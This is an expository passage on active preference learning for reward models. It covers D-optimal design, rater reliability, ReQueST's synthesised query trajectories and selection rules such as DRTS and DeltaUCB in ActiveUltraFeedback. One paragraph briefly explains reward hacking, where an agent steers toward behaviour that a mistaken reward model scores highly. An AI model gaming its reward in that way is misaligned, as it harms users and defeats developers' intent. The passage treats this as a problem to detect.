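Before the shop has any labels, it might predict a probability of 0.5 for every pair, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Two comparisons with feature differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give a determinant of 0.0625. Two comparisons of (1, 0) give a determinant of zero, because neither provides any information about warmth. D-optimal design therefore spreads the labels over different features without a separate rule for diversity. It also needs many labels to get started. Liu and colleagues list language models that represent each response with 4,096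 numbers. With these models, the determinant stays at zero until the shop has at least 4,096 comparisons, unless it starts with some prior information.

Unrestricted synthesis pushes this method towards extremes. If the shop can write any answers it likes, it can replace (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (10, 0) and (0, 10). The determinant rises from 0.0625 to 625, and the ellipse shrinks to a hundredth of its former area. The formula sets no upper limit, so the shop could go on to 100 or 1,000.

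Once the shop has some labels, the factor p(1 − p) limits how extreme the differences get, but only in some directions. Suppose the current estimate gives detail and warmth a weight of 1 each. A difference of (10, 0) then makes the rater's choice nearly certain, so it adds almost no information. A difference of (10, −10) still predicts a tie, because the extra detail exactly offsets the missing warmth. Paired with an ordinary comparison of (1, 0), it gives a determinant 100 times as large as (1, −1) would. The program would therefore synthesise two answers that the chatbot would not write, one extremely detailed and cold, the other extremely warm and nearly empty. The estimate that they are equally good comes from mild answers, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for such extreme ones.

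A candidate pool prevents this because it limits feature differences to those between answers the chatbot has already given. Another option is to compare behaviours that somebody might want. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for these methods, describes a rule that picks two plausible reward functions that disagree strongly and works out the best behaviour under each. The rater then compares those two behaviours. Other rules in the library, including some borrowed from duelling bandits, look for the best behaviour without trying to learn the whole reward function.

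### The 2026 guarantee

D-optimal design aims to estimate all the weights precisely, but the shop may only need to know which answer in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026) build a method for that second aim in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Suppose the shop thinks one pair's quality gap is between 1 and 5, and another's is between −0.2 and 0.5. It should query the second pair, because that range includes zero and either answer could be better. The first range is entirely above zero, so the shop already knows which answer in that pair is better. A rule that always queries the pair with the widest range would still choose the first pair.

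In the simpler of their two algorithms, the program queries the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the range − size of the estimated quality gap

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 for the second. To show the benefit, they consider d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. One pair has a small quality gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Always querying the pair with the widest range takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because the program keeps returning to pairs it has already settled. The new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

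Their second algorithm has the main guarantee, which they believe is the first of its kind to depend on the particular set of pairs and not just on the worst case. The algorithm works in rounds, removing pairs once their order is clear and concentrating on the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it orders every pair correctly. The leading term in the number of labels is ρ* multiplied by logarithmic factors. Each pair has a ratio, which is its variance (how imprecisely the labels determine its quality gap) divided by the square of its true gap. ρ* is the largest ratio over all pairs when the labels are divided among them to make that largest ratio as small as possible.

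They also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same standard. If no quality gap exceeds 4, ρ* is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If gaps can reach 8, the factor is over 370. This comparison covers only the leading term of the label count, which includes several other terms.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The set of pairs is fixed in advance, so the program only selects and never synthesises.
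- The reward difference is a linear function of known features, and no pair is exactly tied.
- The program knows a lower bound on how steeply the rater's probabilities change with the quality gap.
- It can send out the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time.

The algorithm uses the last of these heavily. It finishes by asking the raters every query from its main rounds again, because its statistical bound holds only if the choice of queries doesn't depend on earlier answers.

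It takes many independent judgements to tell which of two nearly equal outputs is better. At a quality gap of 0.1, raters prefer the better output 52.5% of the time. If no other pair provides relevant information, distinguishing that from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent judgements. These are hard to get from people, who often repeat their mistakes.

Zhao and Jun regard near-ties as the most informative pairs, whereas Bıyık and colleagues designed their method to avoid them, because the two papers have different aims. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as one error, so misordering two almost identical refund messages is as bad as preferring an insult to an apology. Bıyık and colleagues use information gain, which gives a pair almost no value if all the candidates agree that it is nearly a tie. Their approach seems more sensible for training a chatbot,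 since it matters little which of two equally good answers the chatbot learns to give. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

### Choosing the rater too

Some raters are more reliable than others, so a program can choose who answers as well as what they see. The usual model gives each rater a reliability β and multiplies the quality gap by it:

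P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

A rater with a β of 0 guesses, and one with a very high β almost always prefers the output with the higher reward. If the program knows β, the information in a comparison is proportional to β² × p(1 − p), where p now depends on β as well. For a nearly tied pair, a rater with a β of 3 provides nine times as much information as one with a β of 1. At a quality gap of 4, however, the less reliable rater provides over 300 times as much, because the reliable rater's choice is almost certain in advance, while the frequency of the other rater's mistakes shows roughly how wide the gap is. A program following this formula would therefore assign nearly tied pairs to its more reliable raters and use the less reliable ones for pairs with a wide gap.

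Liu and colleagues note that many of these designs assume each rater is equally reliable on all prompts. That assumption doesn't suit the headphone shop, where an audio engineer may be the best judge of repair instructions but a poor judge of answers in Welsh. They describe a "dual" design that lets reliability vary with the type of prompt and uses D-optimality to choose the pair and the rater together.

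### What the noise formula leaves out

All these methods, except those that model each rater's reliability, assume that the probability of a wrong answer depends only on the difference in quality between the two outputs. This works for pairs that are too close to call, because a small difference implies an uncertain rater, which lowers the query's information gain.

The assumption fails when the rater can't understand the outputs. One of the chatbot's two reset sequences repairs the headphones and the other destroys them, so the quality gap is very wide. Suppose the gap is 6 and half the candidate reward functions favour each sequence. Under the formula, a rater will choose correctly 99.8% of the time, so the query counts as easy and the answer should provide 0.97 bits of information, close to the maximum for a single comparison. But a rater with no technical background would be guessing,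 so the answer would provide no information.

The guess can also badly mislead the program, which treats it as nearly certain evidence and shifts the odds by a factor of about 400 towards the candidates it supports. Half the time, it supports candidates that rank the destructive sequence higher. The 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used would limit the factor to 19, but the program would still rate the query as one of the best available.

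Scoring rules may even favour such queries. Information gain favours pairs on which the candidates disagree confidently, and D-optimal design favours large feature differences. Outputs that no person can follow may well have both properties, and free synthesis makes more of them available. Selecting from a pool excludes outputs that the chatbot would never produce, but not the reset sequences, which it writes every day.

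The extensions to the basic model help only partly. Bıyık and colleagues tested a penalty for hard-to-interpret queries, but it would treat the reset sequences as easy to compare if they differ mainly in one feature, whether they work. If a baffled rater presses "About Equal", the program treats the answer as evidence that the two sequences have similar rewards. A separate reliability for each rater and type of prompt could represent the problem, since a β near 0 makes the query uninformative. But the program has to estimate β from the answers, and an even split could mean either that the sequences are equally good or that nobody can judge them. To tell these apart, it needs information beyond the comparisons, such as an expert's answer or the "unable to compare" button that Christiano and colleagues gave their raters.

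Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person, and testing it with a simulated rater built on the same model can't reveal that model's errors.

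## Synthesised agent behaviour labelled by simulated raters

A program that selects from a pool can't learn how a rater would judge a car leaving the road until that accident has happened and been recorded. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead synthesise behaviour for a rater to label, using a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). They tested it only with simulated raters, though a later study ran it with human contractors in a 3D environment.

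### How ReQueST builds a query

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the frames of a driving game and the steering, gas and brake inputs at each frame. ReQueST first trains a generative model to estimate how realistic a trajectory is, using recordings of an agent taking random actions in the training environment. This step involves no rater. One part of the model estimates how likely each starting state is, and another, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The likelihood of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each subsequent state given the previous state and action. If the states are images, an encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers (32 in the driving game), and a decoder turns the list back into an image.

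An optimiser then adjusts an imaginary trajectory to get the highest value of

acquisition score + λ × log-likelihood of the trajectory

The developer sets λ, the weight given to realism. Suppose a car driving backwards through a hedge has an acquisition score of 0.6 and a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, while a car clipping the kerb has a score of 0.2 and a likelihood of 1 in 10. The hedge example ranks higher when λ is 0, but raising λ to 0.1 brings its total to about −0.09, below the kerb example's total of about −0.03.

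The rater labels each step of the finished trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues say comparisons would also work in principle. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction sets the reward. In the driving game, a good step is worth 10, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −1. ReQueST then synthesises new trajectories using the retrained networks, and the cycle repeats until the rater is satisfied with the reward model. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after the cycle ends, using the dynamics model to plan ahead.

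The random actions at the start may still cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues reply that one generative model can serve many tasks, which spreads this risk across them, and that developers could instead train the model on recordings of safe experts and past failures.

### What each acquisition function exposes

The ideal score for a trajectory would be how much the agent's performance improves after the rater labels it. This improvement is impractical to calculate and depends on a test environment the developer may not know. ReQueST instead uses four simpler scores and normally synthesises a separate trajectory for each in every round.

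One score, ensemble disagreement, uses KL divergence to measure how far each network's prediction is from the average of the four at each step. This equals the information gain that Bıyık and colleagues use, with the four networks as the candidates. In the driving game, this score produced a car that drives to the edge of the road and slows down.

Another score is the total predicted reward. Planning steers the agent towards behaviour with high predicted reward, so if the reward model predicts high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted, the agent can behave very badly. AI researchers call this reward hacking. ReQueST synthesises the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and sends it to the rater before any agent acts on it. If the rater labels it neutral or unsafe, the developer has found an error in the reward model. In the driving game, these queries showed a car following the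 road and taking a turn, as they should once the reward model is accurate.

ReQueST also synthesises the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward. In the driving game, the car in this trajectory drove off the road as fast as possible. These queries add examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary driving data may lack, and let the rater check whether the reward model identifies it correctly.

The last score is novelty, which rises with the distance between a trajectory's states and those the rater has already labelled. It helps most at the start, when the four networks have been trained on too little data for their disagreement to be reliable. Most of the labelled driving data showed a moving car, so the most novel trajectory showed a stationary one.

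### The three test beds

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, on a simple map and on the video game Car Racing.

| | MNIST digits | 2D navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One synthesised image | One move from the starting corner | A drive of 50 steps |
| Label | Which digit it is | Whether the move ends in the goal, the trap or neither | Whether the car is on new road, off the road or on road it has already covered |
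| Training conditions | Digits 5 to 9 | Agent starts in the lower-left corner | Ordinary game |
| Test conditions | Digits 0 to 4 | Agent starts in the upper-right corner | The same |

For MNIST, the simulated rater is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a query using the labels of the most similar stored digits. In navigation, the simulated rater checks the agent's position against the known goal and trap. Reddy and colleagues say that the simulated rater for Car Racing uses a ground-truth reward function.

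In the main baseline, adapted from Christiano and colleagues, an agent acts in the training environment to pursue the rewards learned so far, and the rater labels its real behaviour. In a simpler baseline, the rater labels the behaviour of an agent that acts at random. Each result averages three runs with different random seeds, which is a small number for this kind of training.

ReQueST beat both baselines in all three test environments. The MNIST result is the least surprising, because the baselines could only send images of the digits 5 to 9 for labelling, and the test contained only the digits 0 to 4. ReQueST's generative model had learned from images of all ten digits.

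### The trap in the far corner

The navigation map has its goal in the lower left, near where the agent starts in training, and its trap in the upper right, near where the agent starts in the test. Reddy and colleagues deliberately changed the starting position between training and test. An agent that starts near the goal doesn't need to cross the map to reach it, and random moves rarely take it as far as the trap.

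Neither baseline learned about any unsafe positions, and their agents never completed the task in the test. Reddy and colleagues report a 75% failure rate for these agents, which appears to count only the runs that ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

This test also shows how high-reward queries expose errors in the reward model. Before the first query, the model had learned from a few demonstrations of an agent moving up and to the right until it reached the goal. It predicted even higher reward further in that direction, so the first high-reward queries appeared in the upper-right corner of the map, past the goal. The simulated rater labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal, the low-reward queries inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges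 of both.

But high-reward queries may not have been necessary to correct the error. When Reddy and colleagues removed one acquisition function at a time, the navigation reward model became less accurate only when they removed the uncertainty function. On such a small map, the other queries could evidently make up for the missing high-reward ones. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward queries hurt most, because the car seldom leaves the road unless it is deliberately driven off.

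Another comparison separates the benefit of synthesising behaviour from the benefit of optimising it. The baseline also used the generative model but sampled from it at random, which in navigation gave positions spread evenly over the map, some of them inside the trap. A program could therefore find the trap without an acquisition function, as long as it could query positions the agent had never reached. ReQueST still needed fewer queries than this baseline in navigation and MNIST, and did much better in Car Racing.

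Reddy and colleagues didn't test the obvious compromise of drawing a large pool of trajectories from the generative model and sending the rater the highest-scoring ones. Their results therefore can't show whether optimising a trajectory directly is better than selecting from such a pool.

### How realistic a query should be

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to see how much realism helped, and found a different answer in each test. For MNIST, an intermediate value worked best. Lowering λ allowed less realistic images, which improved the classifier up to a point.

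In navigation, λ = 0 worked best, but the experiment compared it only with strict feasibility, in which every state has to follow from the one before it. The paper describes this comparison as a sanity check that λ = 0 should win. Each query is a single move from the starting corner, and the agent's top speed is a hundredth of the map's width per step. If that limit also applies to queries, a strictly feasible query can show only positions right beside the corner. With λ = 0, the move can end anywhere on the map, even though an agent at top speed would need more than 140 steps to cross it diagonally. Even an impossible move is easy to label, because the label depends only on where the move ends.

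Strict feasibility, where the optimiser chooses the actions and the dynamics model generates every frame that follows, worked best in Car Racing. With λ at zero, the drives scored higher on the acquisition functions but looked less realistic, and in the novelty queries the car drove towards the white void beyond the edge of the map.

According to an appendix, ReQueST's original optimisation failed in Car Racing, producing incomprehensible drives even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the likelihood comes from a learned model, which can be wrong about strange inputs. The optimiser may find frames to which the model assigns a high likelihood even though they look like nothing in the game.

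In the new version, every synthesised drive starts from a real frame recorded in the game, and the optimiser can no longer set the later frames freely. At each step, the dynamics model predicts five possible next states with a weight for each, and the optimiser can change only the weights. The resulting drives were easier to understand. The λ experiment probably used this version. If so, even its least realistic setting in Car Racing was more restricted than λ = 0 in the other tests.

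### Building feasible queries more cheaply

Later methods mostly keep queries feasible from the start. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes its queries from the agent's own planning. To choose an action, the agent samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps those with the highest predicted reward and samples new ones near them. After several rounds, the sequences converge on the behaviour that the current reward model scores highest. The method saves predicted trajectories from every round in a pool and selects the pairs with the highest information gain. The early rounds provide variety, while the last round provides high-scoring behaviour, much like ReQueST's high-reward queries.

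In a simple maze, Liu, Datta and colleagues' agent reached the goal every time after 60 simulated comparisons and 30 practice runs. PEBBLE, a leading method without a dynamics model, needed 200 practice runs. But the dynamics model had already used 1,000 runs, and PEBBLE's initial exploration had used 150, so the totals are 1,030 runs for their method and 350 for PEBBLE. Their method saves practice runs only if several users or tasks share the dynamics model, as the researchers intend.

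Changing the environment can also make unusual queries feasible. *CRED* (2026) designs both the environment and the two trajectories a rater compares, because the environment determines which trajectories are possible and what they can reveal. On the navigation map, for instance, a developer could start the agent beside the trap instead of sending it across the map in one move.

Even a feasible query depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model used to synthesise it. *RENEW* (2026) uses preference labels to repair dynamics models. Its simulated rater sees two predictions of the next state and picks the one closer to the true next state. A basic version of this method needed about a million labels to match training on 1,000 real transitions. *RENEW* needs 1,600 labels to reduce the errors of a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. But a person who doesn't know the true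 next state couldn't give the same labels.

Synthesis can also keep the rater waiting. For this reason, Bıyık and Sadigh stopped optimising each pair of robot movements and instead sampled 500,000 pairs once and selected every query from those. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) measured the delay when they ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user. Each 50-step drive took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise. Their safest ReQueST model needed 75 drives, which meant about four hours of waiting and less than two hours of labelling.

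Their alternative is to have a person drive the car inside the learned simulator, making some mistakes on purpose, and to sample queries from the recordings. Ten 30-second drives were enough. On a standard measure of variety, these queries scored 25.6, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's. The agents trained on them also earned more reward, but with ten trials each, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A person who knows the game can apparently find useful situations faster than the optimiser, much as Beygelzimer and colleagues argued for rare classes.

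### When the test matches the training

ReQueST's advantage in MNIST and navigation depended on the shift between training and test. In the training environment, it did only as well as the baselines or worse, according to another appendix result. Reddy and colleagues conclude that real trajectories are more useful when conditions stay the same. But ReQueST also beat the baselines in Car Racing, where there was no shift. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the baselines' queries, which were too alike and rarely showed the car off the road.

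Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with real behaviour. Many methods select queries from everything the agent has done since training began. On a small navigation task, they plotted the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and these clips usually lay outside the area that the current policy visits. Labels for such clips may improve the reward model overall but do little to help the agent with what it is now trying to do.

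Their remedy is to pick clips at random from the agent's ten most recent trajectories, using a single reward model and no acquisition function. The full method also changes how the agent trains and how it reuses labels. On nine simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with five runs each, it learned more from the same number of labels than two leading methods that select by ensemble disagreement. A separate test showed that recent clips helped on their own, since performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the agent's whole history. A scripted rater that knew the true rewards supplied every label.

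Hu and colleagues test their agents on the same tasks they train on, which explains the apparent contradiction with the trap result, where the most valuable labels were for positions the agent never visited. An agent that always starts beside the goal can learn its task without knowing about the trap, so labels from the far corner would not help it. If somebody later starts it in that corner, those labels matter more than any others. A developer therefore has to guess how much conditions will change after training before deciding how far queries should differ from the agent's current behaviour.

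When an expert steps in to correct an agent, the method in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) forecasts the states the agent is likely to reach next and turns the correction into preference labels for those states.

### Labels for unreadable queries

ReQueST's simulated raters label every query, even one that a person couldn't understand. This hardly matters in navigation, where a person could also see whether a dot on a map lies inside the trap. It matters more for MNIST, because every image has some nearest neighbours and so the simulated rater assigns a digit even to a smudge. Reddy and colleagues describe the uncertain digits as ambiguous but coherent and the novel ones as grainy. They didn't measure how many of either kind people could read.

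The best value of λ could therefore be different with people. Suppose a correctly labelled strange image gives 1 unit of information and a correctly labelled ordinary image gives 0.8. A simulated rater labels both correctly, so strange images are more informative. If people can read only 60% of the strange images but 95% of the ordinary ones, strange images give 0.6 units on average and ordinary images give 0.76. The gap would be wider if people guessed at the rest, because some of the guesses would be wrong.

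The same problem affects Reddy and colleagues' explanation of the Car Racing result. They say that realistic queries make sense there partly because people may find unrealistic ones hard to interpret. That is a good reason to prefer realistic queries in practice, but it can't explain why they scored better in this experiment, since no person had to interpret them to label them. The researchers found the early drives incomprehensible when they looked at them, but the simulated rater would have labelled those too.

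In Car Racing, the simulated rater's labels may have been wrong. The frames came from a learned simulator rather than the game itself, so the game's own scoring can't be applied to them. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to simulate human feedback on such frames. According to them, Reddy and colleagues' simulated rater relied on a reward model trained on many expert and random drives. Such a model labels any frame, but it is least reliable on frames unlike those in its training drives, and free synthesis tends to produce such frames.

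Kazantzidis and colleagues gave their raters a button to skip a query. When two people labelled the same 600 pairs of clips, both skipped 172 (29%). Some pairs contained hallucinations (visual errors from the learned simulator), while others were ambiguous or didn't fit the labelling rules. The clips came from a person's driving, so the problem arose even without an optimiser pushing towards strange frames. Labelling single frames, as ReQueST requires, was also partly guesswork. The simulator blurred the boundaries between patches of road, so the rater had to infer from the gas pedal and the approach of a turn whether the car had reached a new patch.

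A simulated rater can skip queries too, but only for reasons the programmer has written in. Liu, Datta and colleagues use one that skips a pair when the true rewards are too close, because people find such pairs hard to compare. It would still answer if a person could make no sense of either clip, as long as their true rewards differed enough.

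## Selecting from pools of language-model responses with simulated raters

A developer can build a pool of chatbot answers by running a language model many times on the same prompt. Choosing which two answers a rater should compare is harder, and recent results conflict. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000, partly by choosing pairs based on the reward model's uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also chose queries partly by uncertainty, but did no better than with random pairs. Both studies used labels from simulated raters. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which responses are in the pool and what the labels are for. Melikidze and colleagues' system, ActiveUltraFeedback, shows the effect of both.

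### How ActiveUltraFeedback labels a prompt

Each prompt is answered by 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. To add variety, the program randomly picks helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty for each answer and instructs the model to follow that principle. The main experiments use about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, so one full pass produces about 1.8 million responses.

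The ensemble consists of 20 small networks on top of one frozen reward model. Each network starts from different random weights, and training penalises it for moving away from them. This stops the networks from all converging on the same prediction where there are few labels. Each response's estimated reward r and uncertainty σ give it a range:

r − βσ to r + βσ

Here β is 1 or 2, depending on the selection rule. The rule uses these ranges to pick two responses for each prompt in a batch of 64.

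The judge, a large open model called Qwen 3 235B, scores each response separately from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average wins. Each score is the average of the possible digits weighted by the probability the judge gives them, so a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 5 gives a score of 4.4. In a test, 14.7% of pairs tied with whole-number scores and none tied with fractional scores. The judge picks a winner even when the scores differ by only 0.01, though a person might call the two answers equally good. On a benchmark with human judgements, it agreed with people 62.7% of the time.

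### Five rules and one small pool

Suppose the headphone shop has four answers to the customer whose headphones stopped working, and β is 1:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A explains how to claim under the warranty | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| B explains how to get a refund | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| C explains how to reinstall the firmware | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
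| D apologises and offers no help | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 to −0.6 |

**InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest range of possible preference probabilities, regardless of how good the answers are. Here, that pair is B and C. In the best case for B, its reward is 3.1 and C's is −1.0, so a rater prefers B with probability 0.98. In the worst case for B, its reward is 2.1 and C's is 3.0, and the probability falls to 0.29. For A and D, the probability only ranges from 0.96 to 0.99. InfoMax therefore sends B and C to the rater.

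**Double Thompson Sampling (DTS)** draws a random value from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest value. It then redraws until a different answer has the highest value, and picks that one too. In this pool, DTS picks A and B about 90% of the time. C's range is wide enough that C is in the pair about 10% of the time.

**MaxMinLCB** is more cautious. For each answer, it calculates the lowest plausible probability of beating its strongest rival, then picks the answer with the highest value. This value is 0.40 for A, 0.23 for B and close to zero for C and D, so the rule picks A. It pairs A with B, the rival against which A's lowest plausible probability of winning is smallest.

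All three rules come from research on duelling bandits, in which a program compares options two at a time to find the best one. DTS and MaxMinLCB aim for low regret, which is the total loss from showing options that are worse than the best. Low regret matters if the shop's customers see the answers while the program is still learning, because the shop doesn't want to send anyone a bad answer like D. It doesn't matter if only paid raters read the answers, because a bad answer does them no harm.

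Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality. **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another. It picks A and D about 83% of the time and B and D about 13%. **DeltaUCB** deterministically picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which here is between A at the top of its range (3.3) and D at the bottom of its range (−1.4). Both rules follow the delta learning hypothesis, proposed by Geng and colleagues in 2025, that the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses matters more than how good either one is.

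### What each rule's labels achieved

Melikidze and colleagues built a dataset with each rule and trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on it. They fine-tuned one copy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. They trained the other copy as a reward model.

The first copy was evaluated on four tests covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The second was evaluated on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the better responses. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's average scores for the responses in each dataset.

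| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for fine-tuning or 0.02 for RewardBench 2. By that standard, all three duelling-bandit rules did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, while DRTS and DeltaUCB did far better. On RewardBench 2, InfoMax beat random selection by 0.019, just short of the threshold.

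They explain the results by the gap in quality between paired responses. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with other excellent responses, so the average gap was under 0.3 points, compared with almost 2.8 for DRTS. InfoMax favoured small, older models, whose responses are hard to predict because they are sometimes good but often not. The preferred responses in its pairs scored lower on average than the rejected responses in DTS's pairs.

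The gap can't be the whole explanation, though. Another dataset always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed the larger model's was better, so it needed no rater. Its average gap was only 1.6, yet it produced the largest gain from fine-tuning, 0.137. Its gain on RewardBench 2, 0.100, was by far the smallest. It led in fine-tuning because of the general chat test, where gains were much larger than on the other tests. Without that test, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for the Qwen pairs and 0.036 for random pairs.

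Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Active selection reduced the data needed by less for reward models, which took about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset built without it.

The evidence for reward models is also weaker than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The higher figures in the table came after tuning. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the one that scored best on the final test, whereas random selection had no settings to tune. Picking the best of 12 results makes a rule look better even if the settings have no effect. The repeats may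 also have used settings meant for fine-tuning. The advantage in fine-tuning remained in the repeats, with average gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random pairs.

Even for fine-tuning, the size of the benefit depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, which are related to DPO but use different training formulas. With SimPO, the gain was 0.166 from random pairs and 0.181 from DRTS, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. With IPO, the gains were 0.123 from random pairs, 0.158 from DRTS and 0.126 from DeltaUCB. The choice of rule could still do serious damage, since training with IPO on InfoMax's pairs cut the maths score from 0.758 to 0.001.

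### Training a policy and training a reward model

DPO's formula helps to explain why wide gaps suit it. It treats a response as having an implied reward:

implied reward = β × ln(probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

This β sets how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the starting model and is separate from the β in the selection rules. For each labelled pair, DPO pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The strength of the push depends on how far apart the two implied rewards already are. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and every pair gets the same push. A label for A being slightly better than B therefore counts as much as one for A being far better than D.

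The label on A and D is much more reliable than the label on A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater picks the better answer 98% of the time when the gap is 4, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.4. About four in ten labels on A and B would train the policy to prefer the worse answer. Even the correct labels would help little, because either answer would satisfy the customer.

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback doesn't make random errors of this kind, since it gives the same pair the same label every time. But if a slight bias led it to score longer answers a tenth of a point too high, the longer answer would win nearly every close comparison, and DPO would train the policy to write longer answers. The same bias wouldn't change which of A and D wins.

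A reward model has to rank responses it hasn't seen, including pairs of good ones. Once it has learned that a bare apology is worse than an explanation of the warranty, another label like that adds almost nothing. It would learn more from a label comparing B and C, because its estimate of how good the firmware instructions are is still uncertain. Training the policy on the same label pushes it towards the second-best answer and away from one that may be nearly as good. This fits the results for InfoMax, which gave smaller fine-tuning gains than random pairs on all four sets of prompts that Melikidze and colleagues tried, but higher RewardBench 2 scores on three of them.

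Reward models also seem to need varied training pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest this is why random pairs did so well on RewardBench 2 and pairs from the two Qwen models did so badly. A reward model trained only on the Qwen pairs could get every one right by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and use the reward model to pick the best of many responses to each customer message. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this use in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and each rule picked two for a simulated rater, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro. DTS performed best, ahead of a version of InfoMax and a rule that favoured high predicted rewards but ignored uncertainty. It reached high performance with far fewer queries than ordinary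 sampling of two responses.

DTS probably did well there because a reward model that only has to find the best response mainly needs to separate the leading candidates, and DTS sends those to the rater. The shop will never send D, so it doesn't matter whether D is slightly bad or terrible. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that InfoMax may use labels to refine its estimate of a response already known to be poor.

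Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they regard near-ties as the most informative pairs. They report that their rules needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. This is compatible with the poor RewardBench 2 scores for DTS and MaxMinLCB, which also produced near-ties, because nearly all of those were between excellent responses. Zhao and Jun's rules would also look for close pairs among mediocre and bad responses.

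### Uncertainty against random choice

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a form of Thompson sampling as ways to choose which comparisons to label. It used 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already labelled. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the method scored highest, until it had 4,096 labels. None of the three methods did significantly better than random selection.

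To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a simulated rater whose exact preference probabilities they knew, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. Disagreement and error were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model, and that uncertainty sampling used too many labels on ambiguous queries.

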